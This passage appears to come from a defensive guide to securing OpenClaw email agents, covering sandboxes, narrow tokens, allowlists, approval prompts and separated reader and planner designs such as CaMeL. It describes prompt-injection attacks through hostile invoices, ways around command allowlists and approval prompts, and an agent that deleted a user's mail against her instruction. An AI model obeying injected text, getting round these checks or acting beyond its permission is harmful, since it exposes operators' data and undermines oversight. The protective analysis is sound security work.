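2. **Install updates promptly.** A local gateway was still vulnerable to ClawJacked, and an update removed that flaw without taking away any useful function.
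3. **Install few skills from strangers.** Write simple ones at home. For the rest, read the text and scripts, scan the package and pin the version.
4. **Admit senders by permanent ID.** Pairing already does much of this for an agent with one user. Teams whose members don't all trust each other also need separate gateways.
5. **Run the security audit after every change.** It finds settings that have become unsafe, but the operator still has to correct those that it can't repair automatically.

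The command `openclaw security audit` compares the installation with a catalogue of known problems, assigns each finding a severity and offers automatic repairs for some. OpenClaw presents it as a way to check whether an installation still has its safe defaults. This is useful because operators often loosen a setting to solve a problem and forget to change it back.

A settings audit can't show whether the people on an allowlist are trustworthy or still control their accounts. It can't predict whether the model will follow malicious instructions in an invoice, or what a web page linked from a skill will contain next week, and it can't check for flaws that nobody has reported. After a suspected compromise, a clean result means little, because an attacker with shell access to the host could have altered the audit program.

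## Sandboxes, limited credentials and approval of commands

An audit can't predict whether the model will follow malicious instructions in an invoice, so the operator also has to plan for the possibility that it will. Isolation, least privilege and human approval limit the damage even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

Isolation means running the agent's commands where they can reach only chosen files, processes and networks. This works only if the barrier holds and nothing valuable is on the agent's side of it. Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs, such as permission to read mail but not to delete it. It requires an operator who can say in advance what the task needs, and a mail or chat service that offers sufficiently narrow permissions.

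Human approval means the software holds an action until a person allows it. This works only if the person sees the real action, understands it, and is still paying attention at the fiftieth approval request.

### What OpenClaw permits by default

OpenClaw has one setting for which commands may run on the host and another for when to ask a person first. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the defaults are "full" and "off", so any command runs without approval. Sandboxing is also off by default. If instructions in a supplier's email cause the model to run a command, that command can therefore do whatever the operator's account can do.

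By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking for approval. Its documentation calls the missing prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" for a single trusted operator. *Safer Than YOLO*, the project's announcement of a new approval mode, adds that skipping prompts keeps commands fast. It says this suits trusted local automation and agents that already run in an outside sandbox, but is too blunt to be the only good answer for everyday use. The project kept the default because it didn't want to take the choice away from operators.

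This reasoning is sound for an agent that reads only what its operator writes, but weaker for one that reads email, because trusting the operator doesn't make a supplier's text trustworthy. The project advises using a sandbox and strict tool allowlists for any agent that touches untrusted input, so an operator who connects a mailbox without changing any other settings is not following its advice.

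OpenClaw also publishes a hardened configuration as a starting point. It keeps the gateway local, leaves the agent with messaging tools, and blocks commands, file tools and scheduled jobs. The operator then turns tools back on one at a time, and so has to decide on each one. The invoice agent couldn't save an invoice or create its Friday job with these settings, so its operator would have to loosen them.

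### What the container restricts

With sandboxing on, OpenClaw runs commands and file tools in a container, which shares the core of the host's operating system but has its own files and processes. OpenClaw gives its default container these restrictions:

- It has no network, so a command can't download a program or upload a file.
- Its root filesystem is read-only, so a command can't replace the container's system programs.
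- Commands run as an ordinary user, without the administrator's powers that would make it easier to break out.

The web page attack that McCauley and colleagues used against OpenClaw would have failed here at its first step, because the injected command had to download a script. While a sandbox is active, OpenClaw also rejects the model's requests to run commands on the host. The operator can still turn on an "elevated" mode that runs commands outside the sandbox.

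OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes a "non-main" mode, which runs group chats in containers but leaves the operator's main chat on the host. This helps protect against other people in a group. But if the operator asks in the main chat for a summary of a hostile web page, a command injected by the page still runs on the host. An agent that reads outside content should therefore use the "all" mode.

By default, all of an agent's sessions share one container, so a file created through a hostile email may still be there when the agent processes the next email. The operator can give each session its own container instead.

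The container normally can't see the agent's real workspace. The operator can share the workspace read-only, which also protects its memory files from an injected shell command, or with write access. The operator can also share single folders, so the invoice agent could have the invoice folder and the ledger but not MEMORY.md. OpenClaw blocks sharing of some dangerous locations, including the folders that usually hold SSH keys and cloud credentials, but it can't detect that a folder called "Admin" contains a list of passwords.

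A sandbox makes the agent less useful. The standard container lacks Node, a program that many skills need. Installing Node when the container starts requires network access, a writable root filesystem and the root user. This removes every restriction in the list above and leaves the sandbox with much less protection than the default profile offers. Building a custom container image that includes Node avoids this but takes some technical work.

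### Why private mail can still leave

OpenClaw calls its sandbox "not a perfect security boundary", partly because the gateway, which holds the mail and chat connections, runs outside it on the host. Plugins run inside the gateway's process, so the sandbox container doesn't confine them either.

Suppose the hostile invoice with the fake filing rule reaches a sandboxed agent. The model tries to read the ledger, and the container allows this because the ledger is in a shared folder. The model then calls the email tool to send the ledger to the supposed accountant. If the tool runs in the gateway, the message goes out over the gateway's own connection, even if the container has no network. If the tool is a command-line program, it needs a network, so the operator will have given the container one or let the program run on the host. The ledger gets out either way, because the email tool has to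 be able to send mail.

*So, you want to run OpenClaw?*, by Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy that has restricted OpenClaw on its own managed systems, makes the same point about email. It describes sandboxing as choosing what the operator is happy for the agent to access and to lose.

Other agents have similar gaps. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's sandboxed shell tool restricts only shell commands, while the built-in file tools and any connected tool servers run directly on the host. An operator has to check which parts of an agent are inside the sandbox. Putting the whole agent inside closes that gap and protects the rest of the machine, but the agent's keys are then in the sandbox with its commands, unless something outside holds them.

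### Flaws in the barrier

Like other software, sandboxes have bugs. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) describes flaws that the security company Cyera found and named Claw Chain. Two of them affected OpenShell, one of the sandbox systems that OpenClaw can use in place of a local container. OpenClaw checked that a file was inside the permitted folder before opening it, but an attacker could change where the path led after the check and before the file was opened. This let code in the sandbox read and write files outside it.

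Another flaw let a local program claim to act for the owner, because the gateway trusted a flag that the program supplied. The attack began with code running inside the sandbox, and Cyera names prompt injection as one way to get it there. An attacker could then read credentials, take control of the gateway's configuration and scheduled jobs, and plant a back door on the host. The project fixed all four flaws in version 2026.4.22.

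The default containers have had security flaws too. GitLab's list of OpenClaw advisories includes a flaw that let an attacker escape the container by adding dangerous options to its configuration. In another, the program that controls the sandboxed browser accepted requests without authentication.

These flaws are a reason to install updates and keep valuable data off the machine, but a poor reason to leave the sandbox off. With the sandbox on, an attacker has to exploit a suitable flaw as well as mislead the model, whereas misleading the model is enough under the default settings.

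### Separate accounts and narrow tokens

Limiting what the agent can log in to still offers protection if the sandbox fails. For a company agent, OpenClaw recommends a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own operating-system user, browser profile and accounts. It tells operators not to sign that system in to a personal Apple or Google account or a password manager.

The separate mailbox is probably the most effective safeguard for the invoice agent. An operator's main inbox is also the recovery address for other accounts. An attacker who controls the agent could request a password reset at the operator's web shop, then have the agent read the emailed code and forward it. A mailbox that receives only invoices contains no such codes. The operator can give suppliers the new address or set a rule in the main account that forwards their mail.

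Narrow tokens limit what the agent can do in an account. A token is a credential that a service issues to a program, often with fewer permissions than the account's owner has. Google, for example, can let a program read Gmail messages but not send or delete them. The invoice agent needs nothing more to process incoming mail, and with such a token the mail service rejects any request to delete a message. This limit holds whatever the model outputs, and even if the attacker has escaped the sandbox, as long as no stronger credential is within reach.

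An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can still read everything in it, and may be able to send the contents elsewhere through another tool. The operator also has to give the agent a broader token when the task grows, for example to include answering suppliers. Operators may be tempted to grant that access on the first day to save trouble later, but this defeats the purpose of limiting credentials.

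Credentials should be stored where the agent can't read them. OpenClaw advises storing secrets in the gateway's environment or configuration, not in prompts or files the agent can reach. This achieves little with the default command settings, because commands run on the gateway's machine under the same account as the gateway. Restrictive file permissions keep out other users of the machine, but not the agent. The advice works once commands run in a container or under a different user.

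OpenClaw's cloud workers are temporary machines that carry out a session's coding work and connect back to the gateway. Each gets a new credential that expires after ten minutes, and none holds a lasting key for the model provider, GitHub or a cloud account. The gateway calls the model on the worker's behalf.

This arrangement prevents an attacker from stealing the key and using it later, but they can still misuse the connection while they control the agent, which may be enough for an attack through the email tool.

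### Outgoing allowlists and permitted services

With an outgoing network allowlist, a firewall or proxy lets the agent contact only the listed servers. Thoughtworks calls restricting outgoing traffic "the most underrated control for agent safety". An allowlist would have stopped the injected commands in several of the OpenClaw demonstrations, because those commands fetched scripts from the researchers' own servers.

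OpenClaw's standard container has no network access, so an operator whose agent needs some internet access needs a setup that allows only certain connections. Docker publishes instructions for running all of OpenClaw in one of its sandboxes, where a proxy blocks connections except those to the operator's own machine, which runs a local model. NVIDIA's NemoClaw also limits OpenClaw's outgoing connections to an allowlist.

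An allowlist restricts which servers the agent contacts, but data can leave through a permitted one. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with outgoing network access "can still leak data the agent can read". There are several ways this can happen:

- The server that sends the operator's mail will deliver to any address. Allowing the server allows a message to the attacker.
- Many businesses share the same storage and code-hosting services. An injected command can include a key to the attacker's own account, and the upload then goes to a permitted server and arrives in the wrong hands.
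- Many chat apps fetch a preview of any link in a message. If the agent posts a link with ledger data in the address, the chat service's request can carry that data to the attacker's website.

OpenClaw has had flaws of this type. GitLab lists one in which the model could write a file's location in its reply in a particular format, and OpenClaw would attach the file and send it to the chat, so the agent could read any file on the system without running a command. Another flaw, in the Microsoft Teams connection, involved an overly broad allowlist. When a server refused a download, OpenClaw could try again with the operator's access token attached. The allowlist accepted every address that ended in certain domains, some of which serve many unrelated customers.

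A list of permitted recipients is stricter than a list of permitted servers. If the gateway sends email only to the operator and the real accountant, the agent can't email the fake accountant. But the operator should choose the recipients carefully. The attacker in the invoice example controls a real supplier's mailbox, so an agent that is allowed to email suppliers could still email the attacker.

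An outgoing allowlist is easy to maintain when an agent contacts the same few services every day, as one that files invoices does. It is harder for an agent that researches new suppliers, because nobody can list in advance the websites it will need. The operator would have to approve new addresses constantly or give up on the allowlist.

### What a command allowlist can and can't check

For commands on the host, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* lists five settings:

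| Mode | What happens to a command |
|---|---|
| deny | OpenClaw blocks it. |
| allowlist | It runs if it is on the list. Otherwise OpenClaw blocks it. |
| ask | It runs if it is on the list. Otherwise a person decides. |
| auto | It runs if it is on the list. Otherwise another model reviews it, and a person decides in doubtful cases. |
| full | It runs. |

A basic allowlist entry names a program but doesn't restrict what the program does. This is fine for a program that counts words, but an entry for Python permits almost anything, because Python is an interpreter and runs whatever code it receives. An injected instruction can make the agent delete a folder with one line of Python, even if the usual command for deleting files isn't on the list.

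OpenClaw has an optional check for this, called strict inline evaluation, which is off by default. It requires a person or the reviewing model to approve commands that pass code directly to an interpreter. It also covers less obvious programs that can run code or start other programs, including awk, make and certain uses of find. But the agent could write the code to a file and then have Python run the file, which doesn't count as inline code.

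An operator can close that gap by allowing Python to run only a particular script, such as one that adds a row to the ledger for the invoice agent. The agent must not be able to edit that script, because the entry would then permit anything again. Writing such entries takes more effort than allowing Python, and the agent can no longer solve a new problem by writing a program, which is one of the main reasons to give it a shell.

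Even a careful list of allowed commands depends on OpenClaw interpreting each command the same way as the shell that runs it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28463* (2026) describes a case from February where they differed. OpenClaw treated certain text tools as safe on the assumption that they could only process text they received and couldn't open files. It checked each command as the model had written it, but the shell then expanded symbols, turning an asterisk into the names of all files in the folder. The tools could therefore read local files without anyone's approval.

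Several other advisories follow the same pattern:

- The check overlooked a second command inside double quotation marks, which the shell would run first.
- On Windows, the check didn't account for symbols that the Windows command processor uses to join commands.
- OpenClaw could receive the same command in two forms, check one and run the other.
- In one of the Claw Chain flaws, an attacker could hide expansions in a block of text passed to an allowed program.

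Shell injection has a similar cause to SQL injection and a similar fix. Software can start a program directly and pass the arguments as separate items, so that no shell reinterprets them. OpenClaw used this method to fix a flaw in how it stored a login on Macs.

OpenClaw has made the check stricter elsewhere. It now forces the safe text tools to treat such symbols literally, and rejects command substitution outside single quotation marks. By May it also rejected certain expansions in blocks of text, and it now requires approval for any command that contains such a block. These changes make the check safer, but they also stop more harmless commands.

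The advisories don't show that allowlists are useless. They concern people or models trying to get around a list, and each fix removed a known way to do so. But the rules for running commands were among the most frequent subjects of the advisories Suwansathit and colleagues counted, so operators should expect more such advisories. A short list of simple programs inside a sandbox leaves much less room for these mistakes than a long list on the host.

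### Whether people read what they approve

An approval prompt protects the operator only if it shows what will happen. When a link sent the agent a message, OpenClaw's Mac app used to display only the first 240 characters with a button to run it, then run the whole message. An attacker could start with harmless text, add blank space, and put malicious instructions after the cutoff, where even a careful operator couldn't see them.

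Who can approve commands also matters. OpenClaw can send approval requests to chat apps, and by default many channels accept approval from the chat where the request originated. In an earlier version, a connected device with permission to send messages but not to approve commands could approve them anyway by sending the approval command as a chat message. OpenClaw now tells developers to treat the right to approve commands as equivalent to the right to run them remotely. In a team chat, the operator should name the approvers.

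The number of prompts is another problem. *Safer Than YOLO* calls the "ask" mode "noisy for busy agents", and the project built the automatic reviewer to reduce that noise. *Safer Than YOLO* gives no figures for how often people approve commands or how many harmful ones they catch, so it is evidence that the prompts annoy users, but not that users approve commands carelessly.

The number of approval prompts may still be a problem. If the invoice agent receives 50 emails a day and needs approval for three commands per email, the operator sees 150 prompts a day. If one email in 1,000 is hostile, an attack arrives on average once every 20 days, during which the operator sees about 3,000 prompts. By then, the operator would probably no longer read the arguments of every command.

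Operators can reduce the number of approval prompts by choosing "always allow". Since version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw has tied this approval to the exact arguments and folder, so approving one command doesn't allow a variation of it. The option helps little with invoices, because each one has a different file name and triggers a new prompt.

Approval prompts are also a poor fit for unattended work, because a prompt that nobody answers expires after 30 minutes by default and the command doesn't run. If the Friday job needs approval while the operator is on a train and can't respond in time, it won't produce that week's summary.

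In "auto" mode, another model reviews commands and can approve some of them. At launch, this reviewer received the command, its arguments, the folder, the names of environment variables and some technical analysis. It could approve only low-risk commands then, but can now approve medium-risk ones too. If the review is inconclusive or fails, a person decides. On the gateway, a person also decides after three refusals in a row.

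That list doesn't include the operator's request or the supplier's email, so the attacker has fewer ways to influence the reviewer, but the reviewer also can't check whether the operator wanted the command. It may classify a command that copies the ledger to a shared folder as harmless because its input doesn't show that a supplier asked for the copy. OpenClaw tells the reviewer to treat the command text as untrusted, but this too is only an instruction to a model. Without test results against attackers who adapt to the reviewer, operators should treat it as a way to reduce approval prompts, not as a security boundary.

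Command approval applies only to shell commands, so an agent can send email through a separate tool without approval unless that tool has its own approval step.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost email to her own OpenClaw agent, with no attacker involved. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had told the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

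Her real inbox was much larger and filled the model's context. The software then compacted the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to make room. Yue said the agent lost her instruction in the process. It began deleting mail, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it and end its processes there.

Accounts differ on how many emails the OpenClaw agent deleted from Summer Yue's inbox. Windows Central reports hundreds, as does OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), in a summary marked as AI-generated. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that the agent attempted to delete emails. A speaker at a trade fair, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that it had deleted "her entire inbox". Yue herself wrote of watching it "speedrun deleting" her inbox, which doesn't show how many emails it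 deleted. "Hundreds" is the best supported figure, though these reports all seem to be based on her posts.

Yue had made a request to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it. Nothing outside the model required GPT-5-nano to ask for confirmation in Android Authority's test either. When approval is enforced in software, OpenClaw holds the command, gives it an identifier and runs it only after an authorised person approves that identifier. An unapproved command won't run even if the rule is no longer in the model's context.

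Afterwards, Yue's agent apologised and said it had saved her rule to memory. Saving the rule helps a little, but the rule is still text that the model may not follow, and an attacker can argue against it in injected text.

OpenClaw's approval setting would have stopped the deletions if the agent used a command-line program that wasn't on the allowlist, but not if it used a separate mail tool. Read-only access to the mailbox would have stopped them in both cases, and the agent could still have made suggestions, which were all Yue had asked for.

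### Advice to operators

Official advice mostly favours keeping agents away from anything important. A container without network access would prevent the malware download that the NCSC and its Australian counterpart warn about in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The NCSC's later advice not to rely solely on built-in safeguards also supports using separate machines and accounts, which the operator controls.

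Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to media reports cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*. The article also quotes OpenClaw's security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, as saying he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unfettered access to his business.

Thoughtworks advises people who want to experiment with such agents not to run them on company computers. It recommends a cloud machine, a separate computer or at least a separate user account. It also tells operators to assume that an attacker will compromise the host, and to treat the host as disposable.

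### Four setups for the invoice agent

The table assumes that a hostile invoice has completely misled the model, that the attacker has no other way in, and that the software has no unpatched flaws. In the first two setups, the agent has full access to the operator's main mailbox. In the third, it has read-only access to that mailbox, has no web tools, and can post only in the team's chat. The fourth uses the default command settings but gives the agent a dedicated machine and mailbox.

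| Setup | Run commands on the host | Read secrets | Send data out | Delete mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox for all sessions | No | Only in mail and shared folders | Yes, by email | Yes |
| Sandbox, read-only mail, team chat only | No | Only in mail and shared folders | Only through the chat | No |
| Dedicated machine, separate mailbox | Yes, on that machine | Only on that machine and in that mailbox | Yes, including all invoices | Yes, invoice mail |

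The default settings are the most convenient because the agent can use any program or file on the computer and can therefore handle tasks the operator didn't plan for. But one email containing a successful prompt injection can compromise everything on the machine.

Turning on the sandbox protects the computer but not the mailbox, which many people value more. The operator has to choose which folders to share and may have to build a container image. Commands that need the internet stop working, and the agent can no longer look for a missing invoice in folders the operator hasn't shared.

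The third setup removes the most dangerous uses of the mailbox. The agent can't answer a supplier, archive a message or look up a company on the web, so the operator has to do these things. For an agent that only files invoices and posts a summary, these losses are small. The attacker can still use the chat to leak data through a link or to announce false payment details to the team. The agent can also still read password-reset codes in the main mailbox.

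Running the agent on a dedicated machine limits what an attacker can reach, though the attacker can still do nearly everything on that machine. The invoices, the ledger and the agent's own keys remain exposed, but the operator's personal files and correspondence are kept elsewhere. Injected commands could also try to reach other devices on the same network, so the machine should have a network of its own. The operator has to pay for the machine and keep it updated, and the agent can't check an invoice against conversations in the main mailbox, such as one in which the supplier agreed to a discount.

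The third and fourth setups combine well. A sandboxed agent on its own machine, with read-only access to a mailbox that contains only invoices, can't reach the operator's password-reset codes or delete mail. If an operator has time for only one change from the defaults, moving the agent to a separate machine and mailbox is probably the best choice, because it limits the damage even if the sandbox has a flaw or somebody approves the wrong command.

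## Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

A separate machine and mailbox limit the damage a misled agent can do, but the supplier's text still reaches the model that chooses the agent's actions. Several designs avoid this by having a model with no dangerous tools read the email and giving the tools to another model or program that never receives it. If the separation holds, the reading model can't send the ledger anywhere, even if it follows the fake filing rule.

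The agent that acts needs some information from the email. The designs differ mainly in what they pass to it, and the stricter ones rule out more of the tasks people want an agent for.

### OpenClaw's reader agent

OpenClaw publishes a configuration for a reader agent that handles Gmail. The agent processes each email in a separate container that has no access to the operator's workspace. Its only tool reports the status of a session, and the configuration includes that tool because OpenClaw cancels a run if the list of tools is empty.

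The operator has to add this configuration by hand before connecting the mailbox, because the setup command doesn't create a reader. Without one, emails go to the default agent, with whatever tools it has. OpenClaw also recommends testing the boundary by emailing the reader a harmless instruction to follow a link and run a command. If the transcript shows that the agent tried to follow the instruction, the boundary has failed.

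The hostile invoice can still mislead the reader agent, but that agent can't open the ledger or send an email. The attacker controls only the summary the agent writes. In the published configuration, the summary stays in the run's transcript unless the operator has it posted to a fixed chat. A person who reads it there could believe a false claim, but the text can't trigger a tool call. OpenClaw's security advice also suggests passing the summary to the main agent, which is riskier.

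### How a summary passes on an instruction

An accurate summary of the hostile invoice might include the amount, the supplier's request to send a copy of the ledger to its accountant, and the accountant's address. The reader has worked as intended, but the attacker's request is now in the main agent's context, in neutral prose written by an agent that the operator set up. The summary also leaves out the white lettering and odd placement that might have helped the main model detect the attack.

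An attacker who hijacks the reader can influence the summary's wording and aim it at the main agent. *BrokenClaw Part 2* (veganmosfet, February 2026) demonstrated this on OpenClaw with an email that passed through a sandboxed reader and led the main agent to run code. The reader's sandbox didn't help because the code ran at the main agent's request.

Even a reader that writes free text makes an attack harder, because an injected instruction has to get past two models. Separating the reader from the main agent also keeps a hijacked reader away from the files. But whether the main agent obeys an instruction in the summary still depends on that model's judgement, as it did when the model read the email itself.

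### Messages between agents

The separation also depends on how the agents can reach each other. By default, all agents on an OpenClaw gateway can exchange messages and look up each other's sessions. OpenClaw's *Configuration* describes an allowlist for restricting this, but an empty list permits every pair of agents. If deleting an agent empties the list, every pair is allowed again.

The published reader has no messaging tool, so it can't use this access. By default, sandboxed sessions can also reach only the sessions they started. An operator who adapts the configuration can lose both protections. For example, OpenClaw considers its ready-made "messaging" tool set acceptable for automation triggered by email. According to *Session tool*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation, that set includes a tool for sending messages to other sessions. A reader with those tools and no sandbox could write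 to the main agent directly.

Hostile text can also reach the main agent without the reader agent sending anything, because the reader agent's transcript contains the whole email. If the operator asks the main agent what a supplier wrote last month, it may search the other agents' transcripts and load the original email into its own context.

The simplest fix is to turn off access between agents. If the operator wants the reader to send its summaries to the main agent, both agents have to be on the allowlist. The allowlist applies in both directions, so the main agent can then look up the reader's transcripts. To prevent that, the operator would also have to remove the main agent's tools for reading and searching other sessions.

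### Willison's two-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed a stricter split in which the acting model never receives the summary either. The acting model, called the privileged model, takes the operator's request and has the tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted content. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes values between them.

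If the operator asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email from the controller. The controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as VAR1, and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and again returns only the name. The privileged model then has the controller display VAR2 to the operator, completing the task without receiving any text the sender wrote.

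Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. Any other output could contain an injection, including output that has passed through several models in a row.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also assumes that everything the operator types is trustworthy, which is wrong if someone persuades the operator to paste in hostile text. Because the privileged model can't read VAR2, it also can't make decisions based on what the email says.

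### Outputs that can only be a number or a choice

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends Willison's exception so that the acting model can make such decisions. The quarantined model may return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, or an item from a set of options the developer wrote in advance. None of these can hold an instruction. The software rejects anything else and keeps lists of values short, because a long series of numbers could encode text.

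One of their examples is a shopping agent that uses customer reviews, which anyone can write. The quarantined model reduces each review to two numbers: how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. An injected command in a review can change the numbers but can't reach the model that clicks the buttons. Jacob and colleagues also built a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent, and report that no attack succeeded against any of the three protected designs. They don't count attacks that supply false information, such as a fake review that earns a product a score of 10.

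This suits the invoice agent well. The amount is a number, the date is three whole numbers, and the supplier is a choice from the list of known suppliers. The fake filing rule doesn't fit any of these fields. A short script could check the values and write the ledger row, so filing an invoice wouldn't need an acting model.

The agent loses some flexibility because the operator has to add each new supplier to the list. The description of the work is free text, and if the script copies it into the ledger, the model that writes the Friday summary will read it. The operator would have to keep that column out of the Friday run or replace it with fixed categories such as "repairs" and "office supplies".

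Willison describes a version that needs even less information. In his example, an agent has to find this month's invoices in a set of files and send them to the accounting department. One model run reads each file and outputs only whether it is relevant, and the system then sends the relevant files. Instructions in a hostile file can cause that file to be included, but they can't change where the files are sent.

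### How CaMeL fixes the plan and labels the data

The two-model pattern has another weakness. Suppose the operator asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model requests the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. An instruction hidden in them can make that model return the attacker's address instead, and the controller then sends the document there. The privileged model receives only a variable name, so it can't detect the change.

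*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes this flaw and proposes a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the operator's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python, before any model has read untrusted content. A custom interpreter then runs the program line by line and tracks where each value came from.

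This tracking is a form of information-flow control, a long-established technique for restricting where data may go. CaMeL attaches labels, which it calls capabilities, to each value to record its source and who may read it. Whenever the program calls a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of rules. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, the rules are small Python functions, so no model takes part in the check.

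In the invoice example, suppose the operator asks the agent to file each invoice, add it to the ledger and email a receipt to the contact address on the invoice. In simplified form, the plan might be:

```
email    = get_new_email()
supplier = ask_reader(email, "supplier", type=known_supplier)
amount   = ask_reader(email, "total due", type=number)
contact  = ask_reader(email, "contact address", type=email_address)
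save_attachment(email, folder="Invoices")
add_ledger_row(supplier, amount)
send_email(to=contact, text="We have received your invoice.")
```

Each `ask_reader` line calls the quarantined model. The interpreter labels the values as follows:

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Folder name | Operator's request | Trusted |
| Text of the receipt | Plan, written from the operator's request | Trusted |
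| Supplier and amount | Email | Untrusted |
| Contact address | Email | Untrusted |

The operator's rules allow the agent to save attachments and write untrusted amounts into the ledger. The agent may send email only to addresses that come from a trusted source or are on an approved list.

When the hostile invoice arrives, the fake filing rule reaches only the quarantined model. That model can't add a line to the program, and no existing line sends the ledger to anyone. At most, it can return the fake accountant's address as the contact address. The interpreter then reaches the last line, finds an unapproved address that came from the email, and blocks the message or asks the operator to approve it. If the operator approves it, the attacker gets only a receipt, not the ledger.

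*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case in a mathematical model of agents. A recipient's address taken from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted label, however many steps it passes through. The researchers prove a property called noninterference, roughly meaning that changing the untrusted input can't change any result labelled as trusted. This guarantee doesn't cover the address, so the rule has to check its label before the email goes out.

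Willison also points out a privacy benefit. The planning model needs to be capable, but it sees only the operator's request. The quarantined model has an easier job and could run on the operator's own computer. The operator could then use a strong remote model for planning without sending it the invoices. A small local model may be easier to mislead, but the only harm it can do here is to return false values.

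### What an attacker can still do

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted content can't add steps to the plan, provided that the interpreter works correctly and every tool call goes through it. The values taken from that content can still be false. If the attacker's invoice lists €5,000 for work that cost €500, the quarantined model reads the number and the script records it.

An injection can also make the quarantined model misread a genuine figure. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes an instruction that makes an agent report an invoice total of $50 instead of $500. The paper also notes that a payment the operator expected can go to the wrong account. A rule that checks the account can catch this, but somebody has to write it. It may be impossible to write a rule that catches a misleading summary, and CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded such attacks from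 its aims.

Data can also leak through what the program does, even if no tool call contains that data. If a plan fetches an outside web page once for each unpaid invoice, the page's owner can count the invoices. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system.

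CaMeL's protection also depends on correct labels. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) warns that a value loses its label once it enters a model's conversation, for example as part of a summary. Notes in MEMORY.md lose the record of where they came from too, so an operator who adopts CaMeL would still need controls on what the agent writes to memory.

### "Handle whatever my inbox needs"

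These designs work best when the operator can say in advance what should happen. The planning model can plan almost nothing from a request like "Handle whatever my inbox needs", because the right steps depend on emails it isn't allowed to read. OpenAI advises users against such broad requests, but many people want an email agent that can handle them.

One answer is to plan for the kinds of email likely to arrive. The quarantined model sorts each email into one of a fixed set of categories, and the program has a branch for each category. The program files invoices, drafts calendar entries for meeting requests, labels newsletters and leaves everything else for the operator. An attacker can write an email that triggers any branch, but each branch contains only steps that the planning model wrote beforehand.

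Those steps still have to be safe when the wrong email triggers them. A branch that sends customers a copy of an invoice on request needs a rule to check that the invoice belongs to the person asking. The operator has to anticipate this, and the agent can't help with an email that doesn't fit any category.

Poehnelt's *Triage Gmail with subagents* describes a working set-up of this kind for a developer's own inbox. The work is split among agents with narrow permissions, and software outside the models enforces a separate command allowlist for each agent. The agent that analyses messages for security has a three-line allowlist, which lets it fetch and read messages and look up how the mail tool works. Another agent can change labels. Each agent's permissions are the same for a newsletter as for a phishing email, so the developer has to choose permissions acceptable for both.

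Alternatively, the planning model could read the emails and write new steps as it goes. This would let it handle almost anything, but the attacker's text would again reach the model that chooses the actions. The operator could instead approve each new plan, but might do so carelessly, as with shell commands. Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem for these defences to be tasks in which the agent's actions have to depend on the content it reads.

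*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why the rules are harder to write for agents than for phone apps. An Android app has a mostly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation. An agent's purpose changes with every request and may become clear only during the task. Software would have to infer the right permissions from an ordinary sentence, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

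### Security and completed tasks

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output, which raises the cost of running it. The tests used OpenAI's o3 as the planning model and a fixed set of attacks.

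Many detectors had also looked effective against fixed attacks until Nasr and colleagues let attackers adapt to them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, another defence that works outside the model. Progent checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules, but doesn't track where the arguments came from. A model writes the rules for each task and can loosen them later, so the researchers wrote injections that presented the harmful action as a routine, already approved step.

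Progent withstood this. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent, and the adaptive version succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the agent ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers tried only one style of adaptive attack. They suspect that its softer wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. In one of the three simulated workplaces, no attack worked even without a defence. The researchers also build their own security tools on this approach, and the study has not been peer reviewed. The results are encouraging for rules outside the model, but the study didn't test CaMeL.

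Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a model.

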